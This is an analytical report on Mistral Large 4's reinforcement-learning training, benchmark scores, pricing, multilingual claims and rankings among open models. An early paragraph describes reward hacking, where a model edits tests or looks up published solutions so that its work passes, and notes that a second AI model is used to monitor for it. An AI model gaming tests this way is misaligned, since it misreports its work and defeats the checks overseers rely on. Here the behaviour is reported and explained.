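Every token in an attempt gets the same credit, including those in useless steps. This works because useless steps tend to appear in both successes and failures. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts passed, so a pass counts +0.75 and a failure −0.25. If the model opened an irrelevant file in all eight, the total for that step is 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. If it ran the tests before finishing in both successes and one failure, the total is +1.25, and training makes that step more likely.

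Mistral used this method, called GRPO, for its earlier Magistral models, according to Contrary Research. Mistral left out a common penalty that keeps a model from changing too much from its starting version. It does not appear to have said whether it trained Large 4 the same way.

An automatic check can also reward cheating. A model that has to make tests pass may learn to edit the tests or look up a published solution. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, calls this reward hacking and gives such attempts a score of zero. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes how a second AI model checks every command in each passing attempt on Terminal-Bench for reward hacking. A developer needs similar safeguards during training, because each update makes a model more likely to repeat a cheat that earned a reward. Mistral has not described the safeguards it used.

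### What Mistral has disclosed about the training

Mistral used the same environment for Large 4 that Forge customers use to adapt models. A bank, for example, could supply its own software and tests and train a model on them.

In reinforcement learning, "environment" often means the tasks together with the machines and checkers, but it can also mean the general software for running them. Mistral probably means the software, since customers bring their own tasks. If so, Forge customers can repeat the procedure but not the training that produced Large 4. Mistral also says it worked with companies in finance, manufacturing, shipping and other industries to train the model, but doesn't specify what they contributed.

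At the reported rate of 33 billion tokens a day, the model would have generated about 690 billion tokens in three weeks, with a little under half used to train it. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes about six, for a rough total of 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP. That is only 1% to 2% of the estimate for pre-training. Reinforcement learning's share of GPU time was probably much larger, because chips are far less efficient at generating tokens one after another than at processing existing text.

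Mistral seems to have used only its original cluster. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said the company trained the model on its own 10-megawatt cluster in France (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). The 3,800 GPUs would draw 6 to 7.5 MW before cooling, so 10 MW leaves little room for more chips. The same infrastructure had to serve the preview's customers.

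### Low, medium and high reasoning

Large 4 can write out intermediate steps, such as a plan or a check of its calculations, before it answers. These count as output tokens, so longer reasoning costs more and takes more time. Mistral recommends the low reasoning mode for simple tasks, medium for everyday ones and high, the default, for the hardest. Low replaces an earlier mode called "none".

All three modes use the same parameters. Mistral (2026) introduced adjustable reasoning with Small 4 in March, but that model accepts only "none" and "high", according to vLLM. The user's software sends the setting with each request, and the model has learned to adjust the length of its reasoning accordingly. Developers can train this behavior by reducing the reward for long reasoning when the setting is low, though Mistral has not explained its method.

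Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives results for two of the modes and for the preview:

| Version | Intelligence Index | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | 25 | $4.21 | 39.6 minutes |
| Released model, high | 26 | $2.06 | 20.0 minutes |
| Released model, medium | 23 | $1.41 | 14.8 minutes |

Medium mode costs about a third less than high mode and scores three points lower. It scores only two points below the preview, at a third of the preview's cost. For routine work, that saving may matter more than the one point high mode gains over the preview.

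### What improved in three weeks

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, and Artificial Analysis runs each one three times. The preview's 28.3% corresponds to 56 passes in 198 attempts, and the released model's 41% to about 81. If all the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points, so the gain of almost 13 points is probably real. The margin is wider if the three attempts at a task tend to succeed or fail together, but testing both versions on the same tasks narrows it. The true improvement could easily be 5 points or 20.

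Mistral labels the preview's score "self-reported" in its release chart, but said in its October announcement that Artificial Analysis measured the score privately. Both can be true if Mistral published a figure that Artificial Analysis had not yet released.

The new version also used 30% fewer output tokens on the test. Artificial Analysis scores attempts that exceed the time limit as zero, so a model that wastes fewer steps can gain points without getting better at any single step. Mistral has not published the number of timeouts, which would show how much of the gain came from speed.

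In the current version of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis gives a quarter of the weight each to office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Terminal-Bench counts for 10% of the total, so a gain of 12.7 points there should raise the index by 1.3. Because the published scores are rounded, the rise from 25 to 26 could be anything from almost zero to almost two points. If the model improved as much on Terminal-Bench in this index as in Mistral's figures, the other eight tests, taken together, changed very little. That would be expected after three weeks of practice at coding, which teaches a model few new facts about medicine or physics.

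One security score seems to have fallen. Mistral reported 82% for the preview on a test that requires a model to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Stanciuc gives 79% for the released model on CyberGym-E2E, which appears to be the same test. The three-point difference may be chance, but it does not support Mistral's claim of "massive improvements" in defensive security. Human ratings do not show whether the model's code improved either, because reviewers gave marks from 1 to 5 in October but chose between pairs of answers for the release.

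The context window may have changed too. Artificial Analysis lists 524,000 tokens for the preview and 1 million for the released model, although Mistral listed 1 million on its page from the first day.

### Why each task became cheaper

The preview was expensive to run. LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called this its biggest flaw on launch day, and Nolan reports that comparable open models cost less than a quarter as much per task. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that the cost per task is the average cost of running one task in the Intelligence Index. It depends on the price per token and the number of tokens the model needs.

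Token prices have roughly halved, according to Maier, from the preview's list prices of $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens to $0.70 and $2.10. The new prices are almost the same as the introductory discount prices of $0.68 and $2.09 that Mistral charged in the preview's first two weeks.

The preview's cost per task is less certain. The figure has fallen from $5.54 to $4.21, possibly because Artificial Analysis updates its costs with live measurements of how often a service can reuse input it has already processed. Mistral charged $0.14 per million tokens for reused input in the preview, about a tenth of the normal price, so more reuse lowers the cost considerably.

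It is also unclear whether the $4.21 is based on the list price or the discount. The next table shows what each assumption implies.

| Preview cost per task | Preview price assumed | Total fall to $2.06 | Cost at new prices with old token use | Further fall from lower token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.54 | list price | 63% | $2.78–2.85 | 26–28% |
| $4.21 | list price | 51% | $2.12–2.17 | 3–5% |
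| $4.21 | discount | 51% | $4.23–4.33 | 51–52% |

With the older figure, the price cut removes about half of the cost, and lower token use removes roughly a quarter of the rest. That agrees well with the 30% saving on Terminal-Bench. If the newer figure uses the list price, token use barely fell, which is hard to believe when the time per task fell by half. If it uses the discounted price, the model needs about half as many tokens as before. This last reading best fits Stanciuc's report that Mistral made the high mode 50% more efficient. However, faster servers could also have shortened the time per task.

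Under any of these assumptions, the bill for a customer who paid the list price has fallen by at least half. People who run the model on their own servers benefit only from the lower token use, which is the hardest part to estimate.

### Why the coding index went down

The Coding Agent Index, also from Artificial Analysis, averages three tests. The preview scored 61.7% on DeepSWE, 59.4% on SWE-Atlas-QnA (questions about how a piece of software works) and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench, for an average of 49.8%. The released model scored 41% on Terminal-Bench, which would have raised the average to 54% if the other two scores had stayed the same, but Mistral reports an average of 48%.

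The most likely explanation is that the index changed in between. Artificial Analysis lists three versions for the autumn:

| Version | In use (2026) | Software changes | Terminal work | Questions about code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | September–October | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 2.0 | October–November | FrontierCode v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA |
| 2.1 | since November | FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.1 | SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA |

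Version 1.5 was still in use on 7 October, the day after the preview. The next version replaced DeepSWE, the test on which the preview had done best, with FrontierCode, which grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, a stricter standard than whether the code works. The questions about code stayed the same, but a different AI model now marks the answers, and Artificial Analysis reworded 127 of the 1,306 marking criteria. An answer must meet all of its criteria, about ten on average, so a small change in wording can turn a pass into a failure.

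The released model scored 48% on the index and 41% on Terminal-Bench, so it averaged 51.5% on the other two tests, compared with 60.6% for the preview. If the index was version 1.5, the model lost a combined 18 points on those two tests during three weeks of training aimed at coding. If it was version 2.0, about 44% on FrontierCode and an unchanged 59% on the questions would give the same average. These figures strongly suggest that the 48% is a version 2.0 score, but Artificial Analysis dates the switch only to October and Mistral's post does not name the version.

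The harness may have changed as well. The preview was tested with one that was not yet public, and Mistral has not said whether the released model was tested with the same one. Artificial Analysis warns that settings and software can materially alter a result and that index scores are best compared within one set of tests. The fall from 49.8% to 48% is therefore not evidence that the model became worse at coding. Without the preview's score on the newer version, it is impossible to tell how much the model improved overall.

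### Is there "no sign of saturation"?

Mistral says that the gains from reinforcement learning "continue to accelerate, with no signs of saturation". Showing that each week brought a larger gain than the last would take at least three measurements. Mistral has published two for Terminal-Bench, one from the start of the three weeks and one from the end. Steady progress could produce the same two scores, and so could a jump in the first week followed by a plateau. Maier considers the promise of further rapid improvement a forecast rather than a result.

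The forecast is still reasonable. When the preview opened, Lample expected further gains from reinforcement learning, as Franzen reported, and the model improved on at least one test over the next three weeks. There is also plenty of room to improve on Terminal-Bench, since Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9% on it, according to Nolan. And Mistral has used relatively little computing time on this stage. Even if all 3,800 GPUs had done nothing else for 23 days, the total would be 87,400 GPU-days, less than a third of what Reflection used on reinforcement learning for Beam.

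Beam's score of only 3% on Terminal-Bench in Mistral's chart also shows that computation alone does not guarantee good results. As a model improves, more of the existing tasks become too easy to teach it anything, so Mistral also needs a steady supply of harder ones. Mistral could support its claim by publishing scores from several points in training, plotted against the computation used, on tests unlike the practice tasks. The Intelligence Index is the closest to such a test so far, and the gain on it was about one point.

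## What "more than 160 languages" means

Mistral's figure of more than 160 languages counts the languages in Large 4's training text. It does not measure how well the model understands or writes them, and no test scores by language seem to exist.

### Presence, support and performance

A developer can list Faroese among the languages in a model's training data if the data includes a few thousand Faroese web pages. Declaring that the model supports Faroese is a much stronger claim, because it means users can expect the model to work in Faroese. Only tests can show whether the model writes Faroese well.

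In its October announcement, Mistral applied the figure only to training data. It wrote that a "significant share" of the data was multilingual and spanned more than 160 languages, including all 24 official languages of the European Union, and introduced this as a "fun fact". Franzen accurately reported this as a claim about training. A day later the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 instead wrote, in *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), that the model supports understanding and answering in more than 160 languages. Unsloth's guide to the model also lists "160+ languages" as a feature.

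Mistral itself later made a stronger claim than either. Its page for the released version calls the model "natively fluent in 160+ languages", whereas the preview's page did not mention languages. Mistral has published nothing to support the change, and the gains it reported from the extra reinforcement learning were in coding and security.

Unsloth tags its copy of the weights on Hugging Face with 39 languages. People who repackage a model usually copy such tags from the developer's model card, so the number probably comes from Mistral. It is close to the "40+ native languages" that Mistral advertised for the Mistral 3 family, which includes Large 3. If the 39 are the languages Mistral expects to work, the number of supported languages has hardly changed since 2025, while the training data has become more varied.

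Mistral has not published a list of the 160-plus languages or the amount of text in each. The count may also be unreliable, because developers sort web pages by language with software that often misidentifies rare languages. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues checked by hand samples from 205 collections of text, each supposedly in one language. At least 15 contained no usable text.

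### Why some languages need more tokens

The tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary, which most developers build with a method called byte-pair encoding. The method starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text. It then finds the two neighbouring tokens that occur together most often in a large sample of text, adds the pair as a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Common English words become single tokens because they are frequent in the sample, while words in a language that is rare in the sample stay split into several tokens.

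TokSuite's *mistralai tekken* describes one of Mistral's tokenizers, Tekken, which works this way and has about 130,000 tokens. When Tekken has no longer token that matches the text, it uses single bytes. A Burmese character takes up three bytes, so a six-character word would need 18 tokens in the worst case. Large 3's vocabulary is about the same size as Tekken's, and Large 4 may well use a version of Tekken. Mistral said in 2024 that it had trained Tekken on more than 100 languages. If the vocabulary has not changed since then, some of the 160 languages probably had no influence on it.

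In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues counted the tokens needed for the same sentences in about 200 languages. With GPT-4's tokenizer, French needed 1.6 times as many tokens as English, Bulgarian 2.64 times and Burmese 11.7 times. The next table applies those ratios to a document that takes 100,000 tokens in English, at Large 4's current price of $0.70 per million input tokens.

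| Language | Tokens | Input cost | Share of Large 4's context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100,000 | $0.07 | 10% |
| French | 160,000 | $0.11 | 15% |
| Romanian | 188,000 | $0.13 | 18% |
| Bulgarian | 264,000 | $0.18 | 25% |
| Burmese | 1,170,000 | $0.82 | 112% |

The Burmese version would not fit in the context window. A Bulgarian answer would also cost 2.64 times as much as the same answer in English and take about 2.64 times as long to write.

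Large 4's own ratios are probably much lower than these, since tokenizers have improved. With the tokenizer OpenAI introduced for GPT-4o in 2024, the company's example sentence in Hindi shrank from 90 tokens to 31 and the English version from 27 to 24, so Hindi went from needing 3.3 times as many tokens as English to 1.3 times as many. Mistral reported that Tekken was twice as efficient as its previous tokenizer for Korean and three times as efficient for Arabic. The Swiss developers of Apertus, another multilingual model, compared several tokenizers and chose Tekken, partly because its token counts were the most even across languages.

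Nobody seems to have published the ratios for Large 4, but they are easy to measure. A company that works in Greek or Hungarian can run a translated document and its English original through the tokenizer and compare the token counts before estimating a budget.

### How often the model sees a small language

The amount of text available differs enormously between languages, so developers have to decide how often to draw on each one. A common rule is

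*p*ᵢ = *n*ᵢᵃ / Σⱼ *n*ⱼᵃ

Here *n*ᵢ is the amount of text in language *i*, *p*ᵢ is the share of training that the language receives, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. Languages receive training in proportion to their amount of text when *a* = 1 and in equal shares when *a* = 0.

Suppose a large language has a trillion tokens of text and a small one has a billion, and the model trains on a trillion tokens drawn from the two. At *a* = 1, the small language gets 0.1% of the training, or a billion tokens, which is about one pass through its text. At *a* = 0.3, the ratio between the two shares falls from 1,000 to 1,000⁰·³, or about 7.9. The small language then gets 11.2%, or 112 billion tokens, which is 112 passes through the same text.

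That is far too many repetitions to be useful. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but that further passes helped less and less. Developers therefore often limit repetition. The Latvian company Tilde, which trained a model for 34 European languages, repeated text in the smaller languages at most 2.5 times. During training, it also alternated between giving all languages equal shares of the text and using shares closer to their natural ones.

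Another drawback of a low value of *a* is that it leaves little training for the largest language when there are many small ones. With one language of a trillion tokens and 159 of a billion each, the large one gets 86% of the training at *a* = 1 but less than 5% at *a* = 0.3. Two well-known multilingual models, XLM-R and mT5, used 0.3 for about 100 languages, but both date from around 2020, and nobody expected them to write software or answer legal questions.

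Mistral has not said how it sampled languages for Large 4. If the model processed 33 to 65 trillion tokens, as estimated earlier, even a language with a 0.01% share would have had 3.3 to 6.5 billion tokens. Some of the more than 160 languages may not have that much text on the public web.

### What languages share and where they compete

When a model learns several languages, facts, arithmetic and much of grammar carry over from one to another, particularly between related languages, so a model that has read a lot of Italian needs less Romanian text to reach a given level in Romanian. But all the languages also have to fit into the same parameters, which can lower accuracy. "Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale", the paper that introduced the model XLM-R, calls this the "curse of multilinguality". In its experiments, increasing the number of languages from 7 to 100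 without enlarging the model reduced average accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another from 71.8% to 67.7%.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues measured the trade-off in *ATLAS* (2025), using 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found that to double the number of languages and keep the same quality, a developer needs a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total. Each language then has 17% less text, but what the model learns from the other languages makes up for the difference.

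Going from 40 languages to 160 means doubling twice, which would require 1.39 times the parameters and 2.76 times the text. Large 4 has 1.56 times as many total parameters as Large 3, but at most about a third more active ones. By this formula, the model grew about enough to take on the additional languages, with little or nothing left for improving at the old ones unless Mistral used much more text. This comparison is very rough because the formula comes from ordinary models rather than mixtures of experts, and most of the additional languages probably have a very small share of the data.

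Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025). They trained models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages and did not find a significant penalty for adding languages, provided each one had enough text. Adding languages did not necessarily make the models worse in English either.

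Lample does believe there is a trade-off between performance in other languages and benchmark scores. *These new AI models are built to work anywhere in many languages*, an article about the Mistral 3 family, reports that Mistral raised the proportion of non-English text for those models. Lample told the outlet that most developers avoid this because it slightly lowers scores on the popular benchmarks. If he is right, Large 4 may be somewhat better than its benchmark scores suggest for users who work in other languages. But Mistral may have favoured coding this time, and there is no way to tell without a test in several languages.

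### Whether experts specialize by language

A mixture of experts could in principle avoid the competition by having separate experts for each language. Large 4 has 128 experts in each layer, too few for its more than 160 languages, but some could be reserved for a group of related languages, such as the Slavic languages.

Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues looked for such a pattern in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025). They gave several models the same texts in different languages and recorded which experts each token went to. In the early and late layers, the choice of experts depended strongly on the language. In the middle layers, a text went to much the same experts whatever its language. A plausible explanation is that the early layers convert words into a largely language-independent form, the middle layers work with that form, and the late layers turn the result back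 into words.

The models did better in languages whose tokens followed routes similar to English in the middle layers. To test whether this was more than a correlation, the researchers changed the router's scores to favor the middle-layer experts used for English text in the same task. Results in other languages improved by 1 to 2%, consistently across three models and more than 15 languages. Pushing tokens towards experts that specialized in other languages made the results worse.

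If Large 4 behaves the same way, the additional languages mostly use the capacity it already has for English and French, and only the outer layers need language-specific experts. The model would then perform worse in a language with too little training text because it fails to convert the language into the shared form, even though it has the knowledge needed to answer. Anyone can test this on the released weights, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

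### What the existing tests cover

Mistral did publish results by language for an earlier model, Magistral Medium. *Magistral* includes its scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, with the problems translated into French, Spanish, German, Italian, Russian and Chinese. The model scored 4.3 to 9.9 points lower in these languages than in English, or one to three of the 30 problems. All six languages have plenty of training text, so the gap is likely to be wider in languages with much less. Large 4 is a far stronger model and may have a smaller gap.

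Large 4 could be added to an existing independent comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language*, which ranks models on general knowledge and reasoning in different languages. In a version of the ranking led by models from early 2026, the best average across all languages was 93, two points below the best score in English, and the best score in Hindi was 94. The strongest closed models therefore have little room to improve on this kind of test in widely spoken languages. No Mistral model was in the top five.

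The German edition of Artificial Analysis' page, *Mehrsprachiger Benchmark für KI-Modelle Führende LLMs nach Sprache vergleichen*, lists the 16 languages in the index. Only six are official EU languages (English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish). The others include Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, and results in these would be a useful check on the claim of fluency in 160 languages.

OpenGPT-X's *European LLM Leaderboard* covers Europe better, with tests in all the official EU languages except Irish, Maltese and Croatian, or 21 of 24. Together, the index and the leaderboard cover 31 languages, so a model with results on both would still be untested in about 130 of the 160.

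Most of these tests are translations from English, which limits what they can measure. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) used the translation program DeepL to convert five English tests into 20 languages. Machine translation is cheap and makes scores comparable, but a mistranslated question can have no correct answer. The content also remains American in places. Researchers who built Global-MMLU, the set of questions behind the Artificial Analysis index, found that 28% of the questions in the English original required knowledge of a particular culture, usually a Western one. Multiple-choice questions also do not test whether a model can write a letter in Latvian without grammatical mistakes. Native speakers have to read the model's writing to judge that.

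Mistral gave at least some evidence of this kind for Large 3, reporting that it did very well among open models in conversations in languages other than English and Chinese. The human ratings published for Large 4, however, are for code.

People who run a compressed copy have to be even more careful. According to Unsloth, its smallest version of Large 4 predicts the same most likely next token as the original 90.6% of the time, averaged over seven kinds of text, including coding, mathematics and tool use. Unsloth gives no figures by language. In *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (2024), Marchisio, Dash and colleagues found that compression did the most damage in languages that do not use the Latin alphabet. Automatic tests also understated the loss, showing an average drop of 1.7% in Japanese where human reviewers reported 16%.

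### Other European multilingual models

Several European groups have built models specifically for multilingual use. These models are all much smaller than Large 4, and some of the groups are much more open about their data than Mistral is.

| Model | Total parameters | Languages | What the number refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | more than 160 | training data |
| Apertus | 70 billion | more than 1,800 | training data |
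| EuroLLM-22B | 22 billion | 35 | supported languages |
| TildeOpen | 30 billion | 34 | supported languages |
| EU Institutional LLM | 47 billion | 24 | supported languages |

The number of languages in a model's training data means little on its own, as Apertus shows. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released Apertus in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English. Its training data includes over ten times as many languages as Mistral claims for Large 4, but that doesn't show it is the better model in most of them. Unlike Mistral, its developers published the data and the training software as well as the weights, so a Romansh speaker can find out how much Romansh text the model was trained on. They also reported multilingual test results, on which Apertus was among the best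 of the fully open models.

EuroLLM has a narrower aim. *EuroLLM-9B* (Martins, Alves and colleagues, 2025) presents the model as a response to the neglect of European languages in existing open models. Its successor covers the 24 official EU languages and 11 others, including Catalan, Ukrainian and Arabic, according to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026). The successor's context window is 32,000 tokens, about a thirtieth of Large 4's. The University of Edinburgh, which helped build EuroLLM-22B, calls it "fully open" and reports that it matches or beats models of similar size on multilingual tasks (*Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*). The comparison does not include models as large as Mistral's.

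TildeOpen, a model from the Latvian company Tilde, concentrates on smaller European languages such as Albanian, Bosnian and Estonian. According to its model card, *TildeOpen-30b*, the European Commission funded it through a competition for computing time. Tilde designed the tokenizer so that the same text needs a similar number of tokens, and therefore costs a similar amount to process, in each language. The company released the model without post-training, which it leaves to users.

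The Commission's translation department has also built a model from one of Mistral's. Slator, a translation industry news site, reports that the department released its EU Institutional LLM in July 2026 to improve support for the EU's terminology and all 24 of its official languages. The department started from Mixtral 8x7B, partly because the Commission wanted European technology, and trained it on the EU institutions' database of professional translations. When Mistral released Mixtral in 2023, it listed only English, French, German, Italian and Spanish as languages the model could handle.

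The Commission was able to add the other 19 official languages because it had good text in all of them and the weights were open. Large 4 starts from a much better position because its training data already included every official EU language. An Irish or Maltese public body could test the model on its own documents and train it further if the results were poor. However, adapting a trillion-parameter model takes far more hardware than adapting Mixtral.

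## How the model scores against other open models

Large 4 has many published scores for coding, general ability and cyber defence, but none by language. Mistral cites these scores to claim that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for coding, the strongest open model from outside China, and one of the best models of any kind for cyber defence. On those scores, Large 4 shared first place in coding at the end of October, led other open models from outside China by one point, and came third among the open models that Mistral compared for cyber defence.

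### Coding

Three companies produced the results behind the coding claim. Artificial Analysis ran most of the automatic tests. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, wrote FrontierCode 2.0 and keeps its tasks secret, so it presumably ran that test itself. Surge AI had people compare code from different models without knowing which model wrote it. Mistral published the results and chose which rival models to include.

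| Test | Run by | Version of Large 4 | Test software | Large 4 | Closest open rival shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | probably Cognition | released | not stated | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% |
| Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis | released | not stated | 48% | GLM-5.3, 49% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | released | not stated | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% |
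| DeepSWE v1.1 | Artificial Analysis | preview | a harness not yet public | 61.7% | GLM-5.3, 61% |
| Blind comparisons | Surge AI | released | none (human reviewers) | 56% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 44% |

FrontierCode scores are low because the marking is strict. According to Artificial Analysis, an attempt that fails any essential check scores zero, and one that passes them all scores between 70% and 100%. Large 4 therefore passed all the essential checks in 20% to 28% of its attempts. The maintainers of the open-source projects picked the tasks for the first version of the test by hand. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that this version wrongly marked 81% fewer attempts than other leading benchmarks.

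The test has 132 tasks, and Artificial Analysis gives a model three attempts at each. If Cognition did the same, a lead of 0.4 points would be about two successful attempts out of 396. The margin of error on the difference would be around 5 points, so Large 4 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are tied, and GLM-5.3 (17.8%) and Kimi K3 (17.3%) may be just as good. The one-point lead over GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench is no more reliable, because it is only two attempts out of 198.

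Mistral itself calls Large 4 "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3 on the Coding Agent Index, but Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task. That is a much clearer advantage than any of the narrow leads. It doesn't make the model 47% cheaper, because the count includes reused input, which costs far less than new text.

Reviewers in Surge's comparisons also preferred Large 4's code, choosing its answers over those of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 for 64% of the prompts and over those of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 56%. Mistral's post does not give the number of prompts, so it is unclear how reliable these percentages are. It would take about 50 prompts to distinguish 64% from an even split, and about 270 to distinguish 56%.

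Reviewers preferred Large 4 to Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time. The October preview ranked similarly in an earlier Surge test, where reviewers rated code from 1 to 5. Mistral reported that the preview averaged 3.74, just above GLM-5.3 (3.60) and Kimi K3 (3.59) but well below Claude Opus 5 (4.22).

Large 4 leads or ties in every result Mistral chose to publish, which is good for a company with less computing power than its main rivals. But it isn't clearly ahead of both GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on any single test, so it is safer to describe it as one of the three best open models for coding in October 2026.

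### How test software changes the scores

Artificial Analysis also scores Large 4 lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 25% instead of 41%. Both figures are for the released model on the same tasks, and the 16-point difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

The gap between 41% and 25% probably comes from the harness, the software that runs the model's commands. The 41% is from the Coding Agent Index, which tests complete coding agents like those programmers use. These may have special tools for editing files, and many summarize earlier work when the record of a task grows long. The 25% is from the Intelligence Index, for which Artificial Analysis runs every model in a deliberately simple harness called mini-swe-agent. It gives the model a command line and up to 500 steps, and it never shortens the record, so the model has to reread everything it has done so far. A model may also do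 better in a harness like the one it practised with during reinforcement learning.

Gaps like the one between Large 4's scores of 25% and 41% are common. *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) compares agents running Claude Opus 4.6 on an earlier version of the test. Opus scored 58% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 82% in ForgeCode, a rival harness. The 41% is more useful to developers who want to know what Large 4 can do in a good coding agent, while the 25% is better for comparing it with other models under identical conditions.

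FrontierCode seems to show the same effect. Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives Large 4 a coding score of 18.9 on the Intelligence Index, of which FrontierCode 2.0 makes up 60% and Terminal-Bench 4.0 the rest. If *F* is the FrontierCode score, then

0.6*F* + 0.4 × 25 = 18.9

so *F* is about 15%, almost five points below the 19.7% that Mistral reports. Artificial Analysis uses its own harness for this test, called Stirrup. The other models may have lost just as much in it, in which case the ranking would stay the same, but a lead of 0.4 points could easily disappear.

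On DeepSWE, the problem is that Mistral's chart combines results from several sources. Franzen found that the scores for Beam (44%), Qwen 3.8 Max (51%) and GLM-5.3 (61%) match a comparison Reflection had published a day earlier, while the 57% for DeepSeek V4 Pro matches a run by Artificial Analysis with the Codex harness. Large 4's score comes from a private run in yet another harness. The five bars therefore come from at least three set-ups, and Large 4's lead over GLM-5.3 is less than a point.

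The public DeepSWE leaderboard differs again, Franzen notes, because it uses each model's best published configuration. This rewards a model for having a harness that suits it, which is reasonable, but it also rewards luck. Suppose a model's true score is 60% in five different configurations, and each run has a random error of about 3 points. The best of the five will then average around 63.5%. A model that many people have tested gains more from this than a new one with a single result.

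### The strongest open model from outside China

The Intelligence Index is the best evidence for an overall ranking because Artificial Analysis ran all nine tests itself and used the same harness for every model within each agent test. The released Large 4 scores 26, compared with 32 for the leading Chinese open models at the time of its release and 25 for Meta's Muse Spark Open. By Maier's count, Large 4 is tenth of the 23 models in the comparison. Maier also notes that Mistral itself places Large 4 behind the leading Chinese open models in its model card.

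The score of 38 in older articles comes from a previous version of the index. The preview was 64th of 225 models on that version, according to 商傳媒, and level with GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's closed models. Downing (2026) reported in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that the preview was behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, but ahead of everything else from outside the United States and China.

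On 27 October, two days before the weights came out, Artificial Analysis switched to version 5 of the index and the preview's score fell to 25. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports that a dozen models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. In the new version, 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers.

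One possible reason for the drop is that developers of open models had trained on the public tests, or on very similar tasks, and lost that advantage when the questions became secret. Another is that the new tests are harder in areas where closed models really are better. The totals fit both explanations. Large 4's loss of 13 points is typical of the group, so there is no sign that Mistral had prepared for the old tests more than others.

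Mistral claimed in October that Large 4 was "significantly outperforming any open-weight model developed in the US or Europe". The claim holds for Beam, Reflection's American model, which scores far below Large 4 on every test where Mistral shows both. Beam scores 2.9% on FrontierCode, for example.

The claim is much weaker against Muse Spark Open, which tied with the preview on the index and is now one point behind Large 4. Large 4 is far better at terminal work, where Muse Spark Open scores only 6% in Mistral's chart. If Muse Spark Open also scores about 6% in the simple harness, that test alone puts Large 4 almost two points ahead on the index. The overall lead is only about one point, so Muse Spark Open probably does slightly better on the other eight tests combined. Mistral's description of Large 4 to Nolan as the "best open model built in the West" is therefore fair for coding agents,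 but the two models are about equal for general use.

Raschka breaks Large 4's score down into 40.6 for knowledge work (mostly office tasks), 31.7 for general knowledge and reasoning, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The tests in each group differ in difficulty and use different scales, so the lower coding score does not mean that the model is worse at coding than at office work. Raschka also warns that the index is mostly in English and cannot be used to tell which design choice caused a difference between two models.

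The gap to the best Chinese open model has probably widened since the release. Le Fil IA puts the gap between the best closed model and the best published weights at 26 points, but notes that Artificial Analysis preferred to cite a gap of 3 to 12 points, which included Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet public. If the smaller gap refers to the same index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores at least 46, or 20 points more than Large 4. Moonshot released the weights in November, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a post from Britain's AI Security Institute. Mistral's comparisons from October include only the older Kimi K3.

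### Cyber defence and the effect of refusals

Mistral's main evidence in cyber defence is the Cyber Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September. It combines three tests in which a model examines the source code of real software, as a company's own security team would:

- CWE-Bench-AA has 120 secret tasks. The model looks for a flaw in a given area of a project and repairs it without breaking anything else.
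- DeepsecBench-AA checks how many flaws the model finds from a list that experts have confirmed.
- CyberGym-E2E-AA has 131 tasks, each from a different project. The model finds a memory error, reproduces it to show that it is real, and repairs it.

None of the tests requires a working attack. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), the paper behind the last test, explains how answers to it can be checked automatically. For each project, the researchers found the change that the developers had made to fix the flaw, and collected the developers' own tests to check whether a model's repair was correct.

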